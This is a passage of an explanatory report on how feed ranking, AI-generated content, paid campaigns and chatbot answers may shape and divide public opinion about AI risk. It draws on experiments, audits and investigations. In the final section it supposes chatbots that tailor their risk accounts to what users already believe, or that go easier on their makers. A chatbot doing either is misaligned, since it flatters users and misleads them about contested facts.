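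| Seconds spent | 0.004 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.087** | **0.307** | **0.297** | **0.048** |

The software ranks the alarming post first for Ruth and the measured one first for Omar, using the same formula for both people. For Ruth, most of the difference between the posts' scores comes from replies and copied links. For Omar, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a report lowers the alarming post's score by 0.117.

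Now suppose Omar likes to argue, so the model raises his predicted chance of replying to the alarming post from 2% to 8%. The post's score rises to 0.348 and it goes to the top of his feed too, even if he would only reply to rebut it. Ranking by engagement can therefore give people different feeds or push the same alarming post to all of them.

Whatever Ruth does next becomes part of the history the model uses. If she replies to the alarming post, the model will probably predict that she will reply to similar ones, and they will score higher. The measured post is further down the feed, so it has less chance of collecting the reactions that would raise its score. Ruth's feed can gradually become more alarming without any change in her opinions, because she reacts to what is in front of her.

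The published code cannot show how often this happens with posts about AI. A trained model now chooses what suits each user, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that any political bias would be inside that model, where reading the code won't reveal it. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X has also withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. The weights also keep changing. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the code by the commentator Mick, a like was worth 0.708 by December 2026. Mick also describes new labels that would stop posts that fish for replies from getting credit for them, though it is unclear whether X has switched this on.

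### The feedback loop with real people

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested the loop in a controlled setting. They built a simple news site where each person saw ten articles about the same event, labelled left, centre or right, and clicked on one. People could then say whether they would "like" or share it. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

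With 432 participants and articles in random order, they measured three habits:

- An article was about 1.09 times as likely to attract a click as the one below it. Over ten places that compounds, so the top article had roughly 2.2 times the chance of the bottom one.
- People favoured articles that matched their own position. Those at the political extremes chose them about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and people in the centre about twice as often.
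- People at the extremes reacted more. About half of them would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

They then let clicks change the order of the articles for another 1,534 people. In one version, everyone shared a ranking based on clicks alone. In the other, left, centre and right each had their own ranking, and a like or share counted as a hundred clicks in addition to the click itself. In the second version, people on both the left and the right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

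The three habits together explain the result. People with extreme views give more likes and shares, which move the articles they prefer up the ranking, and more moderate people on the same side then click on those articles because they are near the top. Separate rankings strengthen this effect because clicks from the other side no longer offset it. In simulations, personalisation did more than the reward for likes and shares to separate what people on the left and right read. The experiment tested the two only in combination and at an extreme setting, so the size of the effect on a real platform could be different.

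D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read but not whether it changed their beliefs. Their mechanism also assumes that there are enthusiasts at both ends of a scale, whereas Americans' views on AI risk seem to cluster on the worried side. If the people who react most to posts about AI are mainly the very worried, the same loop would rank alarming posts higher for nearly everyone, and the public would grow more worried without becoming polarised. If committed optimists react just as much, the loop could move the two groups' views further apart. Nobody seems to have measured which groups react most.

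### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence on whether a real feed's ranking changes opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active US users of X in summer 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. At the time, X offered both an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

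The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This meant that some people turned the algorithm on, some turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed but stayed on it.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
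|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans favour | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off were. Turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, which is about enough to take someone from the median to the 55th percentile. The 4.7-point result comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The direction is fairly certain, but the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large.

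Party identity and feelings about the two parties did not change in either case. A measure combining identity and feelings moved by 0.004 standard deviations when people turned the algorithm on, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. The change was much larger for news organisations, whose share fell from 26.7% on the chronological feed to 11.3% on the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

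Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect from turning the algorithm off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 points higher for people who had turned the algorithm on than for those who had left it off, even in their chronological feeds. Long-standing users of the algorithm had presumably followed such accounts already, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

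This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not fully establish it, because no participant turned the algorithm on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older and better educated than those who had kept the default. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such traits, but could not rule out differences in personality.

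It is also unclear why the shift was towards conservative views. Gauthier and colleagues think the effects depend partly on the preferences of a platform's owner. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sees the shift as a by-product of ranking for engagement when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues partly supports him, since it found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. On Quattrociocchi's account, the same system could favour a different side on another subject.

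### When a one-way shift becomes polarisation

When people's opinions shift in the same direction, the public can become more divided only if some people move further than others. Even then, the effect depends on where they started.

A feed that raises one party's concern about AI can widen or narrow the partisan gap, depending on which party was more concerned to begin with. Suppose a feed raised concern among Republicans by 5 points and had no effect on Democrats. Pew found Republicans more concerned by 14 points in 2021, so the feed would have widened the gap to 19 points. In 2026, Pew found Democrats more concerned by 7 points, so the same feed would have narrowed the gap to 2.

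The X experiment may have mildly polarised opinion on the issues it measured. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Since Republicans presumably already cared more about these issues, the partisan gap on them probably widened, even though hostility between the parties did not increase. The sample was too small to test the difference between the groups reliably, and the main results are averages, which do not show how far apart opinions moved.

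The algorithmic feed changed what Democrats saw more than what Republicans and independents saw, but it changed Democrats' opinions less. Among Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% of political content on the chronological feed to 9.3% on the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and independents, they rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Counting the posts people see is therefore a poor way to predict who will change their mind.

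A shift in opinion could become a division in two other ways. First, a feed's ranking might promote persuasive material from each user's own side. X's algorithm gave a larger boost to activists from the user's own side, both for Democrats and for other users, although only conservative activists gained followers as a result. Second, platforms might push opinion in opposite directions. If warnings about AI did well on one network and enthusiasm for AI did well on another, and the two networks had different users, a one-way shift on each would make the country more divided.

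### The Facebook and Instagram studies of 2020

Before the X experiment, the main evidence came from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. The results, published in 2023, showed that the changes altered what people saw, and that the chronological feed also reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but none of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes these null results as robust.

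In the chronological-feed study, turning the ranking algorithm off didn't change users' views. X users who turned it off in 2023 didn't change their views either. If ranking influences people mainly by introducing them to accounts they then follow, a few months without it would reveal little about its past effect. The Meta studies are therefore good evidence that switching to a chronological feed will not reverse polarisation, but weaker evidence that ranking never contributed to it.

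Experiments in which people left a platform altogether, and so also lost the accounts they followed, give some support to this reading. Gauthier and colleagues recount that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving it before the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, but not by enough to meet the threshold that study's researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform also removes news, advertising and arguments with relatives, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

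Facebook and X may also differ. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the X experiment on Facebook, with people who have never used its ranked feed, and few such people probably remain.

### Feeds rebuilt to change hostility

Other researchers have changed the ranking without the platforms' help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered posts on X as the page loaded. A language model flagged posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group of users and added more of them for another. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2025.

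The study followed 1,256 people for ten days in the summer of 2024, using the first three days only to record their normal behaviour. After a week of fewer hostile posts, people felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those whose feeds had not changed. A week of extra hostile posts made people 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the sizes are uncertain, but the two treatments worked in opposite directions, which makes a real effect more plausible. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

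Stray and colleagues tried the approach on a larger scale. For six months around the 2024 election, they assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings. Some rankings favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Another added articles from a range of reliable news organisations. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees.

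The larger study's 1.5 degrees is not quite comparable with Piccardi's 2.11, although Stray and colleagues treat the two as similar. Piccardi's figure covers only feelings about the other party. Part of the 1.5-degree change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which narrows the gap between their feelings about the two parties without making them like their opponents more.

The result also needs some caution because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance of at least one false positive even if the rankings have no effect. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less hostility. The ranking that added news (0.044 standard deviations) and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042) each had a significant effect on its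 own. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds, and changing the feeds on every device might have a larger effect.

It is less clear that ranking for engagement leads to hostility by itself. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which toxic or hostile posts attracted more reactions. In Piccardi's data, hostile political posts attracted no more reactions than other political posts, though political posts as a whole attracted more than non-political ones. The alternative rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes but raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking apparently did not maximise time on the site.

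Neither experiment measured views on AI. They show that a ranking can change, at least slightly, how supporters of the two parties feel about each other, and the Piccardi study shows this can happen within a week. A post about data centres that mocks Republicans or Democrats could plausibly have the same effect, but a post about AI causing human extinction that mentions neither party probably wouldn't.

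### What should carry over to AI risk

No published audit appears to cover what YouTube, TikTok or X recommend to people about AI risk. In an audit, researchers typically set up automated accounts with different viewing histories and record what the platform recommends to each. This can test the first premise of the argument that AI systems divide the public, which is that they show different material to people with different interests.

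Audits on other subjects give no simple rule. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) examined 11,174 YouTube videos on abortion and found that an account's history did not substantially affect the type of video it was offered. *ClipMind*, an audit of TikTok, found that accounts interested in food or beauty received more and more similar videos, but it found no slide into extreme content for accounts interested in war or mental health. These findings don't justify assuming that someone who watches a video about AI and jobs will soon be watching predictions of human extinction. One audit would not settle the matter for long, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) finds that such results are hard to reproduce and quickly go out of date.

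An audit of what feeds recommend about AI risk would need accounts with worried, enthusiastic and neutral histories. Researchers would have to classify the recommended posts by kind of harm as well as tone, because a feed about job losses and a feed about loss of control over AI could be equally alarming. They would also have to repeat the audit over several months.

Until someone does this, the political findings are the best guide, though some should transfer better than others. The scoring should transfer almost completely, because X applies its weighted sum to posts on any subject and so will rank posts about AI by each user's predicted reactions. The persistence that Gauthier and colleagues found should transfer too, because people can follow an account that warns about AI, or one that celebrates it, as easily as a party activist. If it does, turning off the ranking later would not undo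 its influence.

The move away from news organisations is somewhat less certain. If it also applies to AI, users of ranked feeds will hear more about AI from campaigners and entertainers and less from reporters. But X has replaced its ranking model since 2023 and changed what it rewards. In the formula Twitter published a few months before the experiment, a reply was worth 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. In August 2026, a reply was worth 10 likes.

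The conservative direction of the shift does not indicate whether a feed would make people more or less worried about AI, because it reflected what was popular on one platform in one summer.

The effect could be larger for AI risk. In the X experiment, people's views of current events changed but their party identity did not, and opinions about AI are probably more like views of current events. Many people have thought about AI only briefly, and fewer have a long-held position to defend.

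Most disagreement about AI is within the parties, so data on a user's politics would help a recommender system only a little in predicting which posts about AI will hold that person's attention. Their past reactions to such posts would help much more. A feed could therefore separate worried and unworried people within the same party. Polls that compare Democrats with Republicans would not detect this, but opinion across the whole public would become more spread out, and Pew's figures show no sign of that so far.

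## AI-generated content and paid campaigns about AI

A recommender system can only rank what somebody has posted. Generative AI increases the amount of content to rank, because anyone can now use it to produce a plausible article, script or video about AI risk in minutes. Whether this polarises opinion depends mostly on which claims reach which people.

### What cheaper content changes

Lower production costs mainly increase the volume of content. If warnings and reassurances about AI both double, and feeds show them in the same proportions as before, what people read changes little, because they have no more time to read. The extra volume could still divide people by giving feeds more posts to choose from when ranking. A feed with ten new posts a day about AI and jobs has to show most users much the same ones, while a feed with ten thousand can show anxious readers and sceptical readers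 different posts every time.

Campaigners can also use a model to rewrite one argument for different audiences, such as nurses, gun owners and parents. An advocacy group normally wants all of them to reach the same conclusion, so it varies only the reasons it gives. If that works, it shifts public opinion in one direction. Tailoring is more likely to divide people when rival campaigns each concentrate on the audience that already leans their way.

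The third change is that one author can pass for many. Suppose a reader thinks a proposed AI law is as likely as not to eliminate jobs, and that each independent report saying it would is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. Five such reports should raise the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If a single operator generated all five, they should count as one report, and the odds should be only 2 to 1, or about 67%. Mistaking such reports for independent ones makes people too sure of whatever the operator wants them to believe. It also divides people if the reports' supposed authors appeal to only one political side.

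*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business in which paid actors read AI-written scripts in nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. The videos reach millions of viewers. The same method would work for AI risk, which these videos do not cover.

### How much text is machine-written

For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language web articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. By November 2024, about half of new articles were mostly AI-generated, and the share then levelled off. The share in newspapers is much lower. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues checked 186,000 articles published online by about 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. They classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated,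 with higher rates in small local papers and in coverage of weather and technology. Of the 100 flagged articles they read, only five disclosed the use of AI.

Both estimates depend on detectors that make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human writing and misses a share m of machine writing, then:

**true share = (flagged share − f) / (1 − f − m)**

Graphite estimated its detector's false-positive rate (f) at 4.2%, by running it on articles from before ChatGPT, and its miss rate (m) at 0.6%. At those rates, a flagged share of 50% means a true share of about 48%, so the correction is small. But a flagged share of 9% would mean a true share of only 5%. Russell and colleagues used a different detector, Pangram, whose makers claim a false-positive rate close to zero, so their figure probably needs less correction. It still depends far more on an accurate false-positive rate than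 Graphite's does. The miss rate is harder to measure, because a detector may miss text from a newer model or text that somebody has reworded.

The number of articles is also a poor measure of how many people read them. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results, so much of the machine-written half probably has a small audience. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, now tracks more than 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). None of these counts separates claims about AI risk from unrelated content, such as weather reports.

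### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen claimed to report for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email already contained the article's title, and it offered only a written interview. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, describes what he found:

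1. The site had published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines and no named editors. Pangram classed 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so.
2. Code that the site sent to every visitor's browser included a form for giving "the AI" background information and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". It also referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", which is why Johnston thinks Chen was software.
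3. The site's database recorded its editing. The person publishing a story typically took 44 seconds to work through the problems that an automated reviewer had flagged, and pressed publish 10 seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 stories was that they needed revision.
4. At least one real expert took part. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote that he had shared his thoughts with a production of "independent journalists".

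About 15% of the articles (roughly 14) were about AI. They criticised Anthropic, attacked state laws on AI and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and campaigners for violence against OpenAI. Much of the rest favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and Republican Senate candidates.

The evidence of automation is strong because the code and the editing records support what the detector found. The evidence about who paid is weaker. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site's subjects overlapped with Novus's clients, and one article quoted Hynes. Novus also lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes tight restrictions on AI. Super PACs are political committees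 that can raise and spend unlimited sums but must name their donors.

Each link is real, but a shared client does not prove that a payment was made, and Johnston writes "if I'm right" before suggesting that Leading the Future may be behind the site. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the connection "not a smoking gun". Johnston is also not neutral, since he says that an anonymous account run by the same political network had targeted him. His article includes no response from Novus, Targeted Victory or Leading the Future. Leading the Future and OpenAI have since distanced themselves from the site, as Plagiarism Today reports, and it has published nothing new.

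Four links on X suggest that hardly anyone read it. Plagiarism Today also reports almost no traffic or engagement, but gives no figures. The site may have been built for AI companies' software to read, because Johnston found files and permissions designed to help such software collect its articles. Its stories could therefore appear in chatbots' answers even if few people read them, but nobody has shown that this happened.

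### Payments to lifestyle influencers

Build American AI, a nonprofit funded by Leading the Future, is not legally required to name its donors. In spring 2026 it paid for posts by influencers who usually posted about family life and personal organisation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz uncovered the campaign for WIRED after the agency SM4 invited her to join it. Tech Oversight Project, a group that opposes the campaign, reprints much of her report in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

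The early posts praised American AI in general terms. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would help create jobs. Madson and at least one other influencer labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. SM4 then offered creators $5,000 for each TikTok video about the danger of China overtaking the United States. In a sample script, the speaker warned that China could get their children's data and take American jobs, and ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

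The choice of audience matters most for polarisation. In a briefing document, Build American AI described its existing creators as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" and sought left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle influencers as well. Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans in Pew's surveys, so a campaign that made left-leaning viewers more comfortable with AI would narrow the partisan gap, even if its methods were objectionable. The script also does not rebut the dangers of AI, but presents China as a greater danger. A viewer could come away more worried about jobs and privacy while wanting AI development to go faster.

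A separate set of campaigns targeted the political right. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles about AI. The investigation traced shortened links through a tracking address that apparently belonged to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up. It found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Most attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's position on chips and China, and only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

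If such articles calmed Republicans about AI, they would widen the gap that Pew measured. But telling Republicans that the leading AI companies are hostile to them could just as easily make them more suspicious of AI.

Whether the companies' denials hold depends partly on what counts as company funding. The Insider's Russian-language article *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that OpenAI told WIRED it had given Build American AI and Leading the Future no funding or other support, and that Palantir also denied funding them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025. OpenAI describes those donations as personal and says it does not direct the group, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

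Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, gave a different account in a text message quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have meant OpenAI's president rather than the company, but this is unclear from the public record.

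Build American AI has also made its support look more spontaneous than it was. It promoted a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar a name. Some of the advertisements said "Congress must act now", so people who wanted stricter rules may have signed too. Transformer also reports that in June the group admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X posing as ordinary users. A legislator who took the list or the accounts at face value would misjudge public opinion even if no voter had changed their mind.

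### Campaigns for stricter rules

Groups that want stricter rules also pay for campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, spent $8 million on advertising, according to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site about who manufactures anxiety over AI. The advertisements included a mother speaking about her child's suicide. A related campaign, Protect What's Human, used a public relations firm to recruit builders, teachers, parents and veterans as creators. The article also reports that the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder says she turned down an agency's offer to tell viewers that AI was about to destroy humanity. The agency supplied a script that specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. It would not name its client, so it is unclear whether any known campaign group was behind the offer.

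MeteoWeb's *La nuova onda degli "AI Doomer"* (2026), drawing on a Washington Post report, describes an eight-week fellowship that teaches creators who usually discuss romance novels, climate change or gadgets to talk about AI catastrophe. Supporters of AI safety have also paid for sponsored posts. The fellows may well believe what they say, but because the same programme trained them, their followers will still hear the same argument from several people who appear unconnected.

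More of the documented deception is on the industry's side, namely the unnamed sponsor and the fake accounts. Some of that difference may be due to who did the investigating, since The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project both investigate or campaign against AI companies.

Disclosure is poor on both sides. *Transformer* notes that Public First Action, the main group funding candidates who want stricter rules, presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor is Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million that the group passed to super PACs therefore came from donors it has not named, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*.

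The two networks spent similar amounts on the November 2026 congressional elections. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
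| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary even though Public First spent more. Some of the money also paid for advertisements that were not about AI. *The Influence Machine* recounts that one set attacked Bores over deportations, citing his past work at Palantir.

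In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. This result is hard to attribute to either campaign network, because a year of data-centre disputes and AI-enabled hacking could have produced it anyway, and concern might have risen further without the industry's spending. Leading the Future seems to have followed public opinion more than shaped it. Transformer reports that the group endorsed New York's AI safety law after spending millions against the man who wrote it.

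### Whether such messages change minds

Experiments can test whether AI-generated content changes people's views, which campaign records cannot show, but the main experiments cover political subjects other than AI risk. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, an early language model, write new ones on the same themes. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions and 47% of those who read the originals. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found smaller shifts of a few points on a 100-point scale, on subjects including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. The model's messages were about as persuasive as ones written by ordinary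 people.

So a model's advantage in writing static messages has been its lower price, at least for the older models in these studies. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested messages that GPT-4 wrote for 8,587 people, in some cases using their personal and political details. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring did not make them detectably more so. This counts against the fear that AI will divide the public by finding the perfect argument for each person, though the study did not cover conversations, in which a chatbot can respond to objections.

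In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

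That study tested the effect of disclosing a message's author, whereas Build American AI's influencers did not disclose their sponsor. Learning that an industry group paid for a mother's video might put viewers off more than learning that software had drafted her script, but the experiment did not test this.

These experiments also guarantee that people read the message, which no campaign can do. If all 412,000 of Madson's followers watched her video and each moved by 10 points, as in the labelling study, average opinion among the roughly 265 million adults in the United States would shift by less than 0.02 points. A hundred creators with audiences of that size and no followers in common would shift it by about 1.5 points, which an ordinary poll would struggle to detect. Real effects would be smaller, because many followers never see a given post and some live abroad.

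Follower counts, clicks and sign-ups show that a campaign had an audience, but not whether it changed anyone's opinion about AI. Surveying the influencers' followers before and after the campaign, along with similar people who followed someone else, would measure its effect much better. Nobody appears to have published such a survey for campaigns on either side.

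## What chatbots tell people about AI risk

A campaign video is the same for everyone who watches it, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time somebody asks a question. Two people who ask how dangerous AI is could therefore get different accounts, even from the same product. Chatbots' answers might follow any of three patterns:

- Uniform answers: every chatbot gives everyone much the same account.
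- Maker-favouring answers: each chatbot is gentler about the company that built it, so the account depends on which product a person uses.
- Tailored answers: the account leans towards what the user already seems to believe.

Suppose four people ask a chatbot to rate how dangerous Company A's newest model is, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two use Company A's chatbot and two use Company B's. In each pair, one person is worried about AI and the other is not. The numbers below are invented.

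| Pattern | A's chatbot, worried user | A's chatbot, unworried user | B's chatbot, worried user | B's chatbot, unworried user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Maker-favouring | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Tailored | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The average answer is 6 for both uniform and tailored chatbots. Auditors who ask the question without revealing anything about the user will therefore not detect any tailoring. Real chatbots may also combine the patterns.

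Only the evidence on uniform answers comes from questions about AI risk itself. Tests of whether chatbots favour their makers have used news about AI companies and forecasts about the industry, and tests of whether they tailor answers to the user have used other political subjects.

### The chance of catastrophe, according to 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question, put to the models on 6 November 2026, used the same wording as a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a best estimate, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation.

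| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 100%, and few models came close to either extreme. The typical model gave a higher estimate than the typical researcher, but the researchers had the higher mean because some of them gave very large estimates.

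The comparison slightly overstates how closely the models agree, because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which reduces random variation, whereas each researcher answered once. Lasting differences between models and their settings account for about 54% of the variance in single answers, and the rest is chance. Averaging five answers therefore leaves 0.54 + 0.46/5, or about 63%, of the variance. Without the averaging, the models' standard deviation would be roughly 4.6/√0.63, or 5.8 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure. Since nearly half the variance in single answers is chance, the difference may be mostly random when someone gets 8% from one chatbot and 13% from another.

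The clearest systematic difference was by price, which Kauk uses as a rough measure of capability. After adjustment for other traits, the estimate rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 13.2% for one costing $16. If free chatbots run on cheaper models, their users may get somewhat lower estimates than paying customers. Models from Chinese developers gave higher estimates than American ones, by about two percentage points on a 10% estimate, but an overall test for differences between regions fell just short of statistical significance.

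Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less from model to model. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. In the many models that can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer, the amount of reasoning barely changed the best estimate, although the most reasoning raised the top of the range by 2.7 points compared with a medium amount.

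The models' answers about the cause were also largely the same. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers, and competitive pressure, such as an arms race between companies or armies, accounted for 10%. Accidents and poor safety practices made up 1%, and deliberate misuse almost none. The prompt defined each cause and allowed only one choice, so an open question might produce more varied answers.

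### A consensus that people do not share

Kauk argues that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans. If three chatbots gave risk estimates of 9%, 10% and 12%, those estimates would not be independent. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included published surveys of experts, and their developers shaped them with similar methods. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations.

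Someone who asked three researchers instead of chatbots might well hear 1%, 5% and 40%, and would see how much experts disagree. A reader of the chatbots' answers could easily miss that disagreement. The ranges that models gave around their estimates don't show it either, because they describe each model's stated uncertainty, not the spread of opinion among people.

A 10% estimate of the chance of extinction would alarm someone who thinks extinction is absurd and reassure someone who thinks it almost certain. If both accepted the estimate, their views would move closer together, but chatbots' answers may not change people's minds.

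Kauk used a single English prompt, with no web search, no user history and none of the background instructions that companies normally give their chatbots, and counted each model once regardless of how many people use it. The results are good evidence of how models answer when they know nothing about the person asking, but weaker evidence of how a chatbot would answer someone who has spent a month telling it how frightened she is of losing her job. Most people probably don't ask for a probability, and two chatbots that both give 10% could answer "should I be scared of AI?" very differently.

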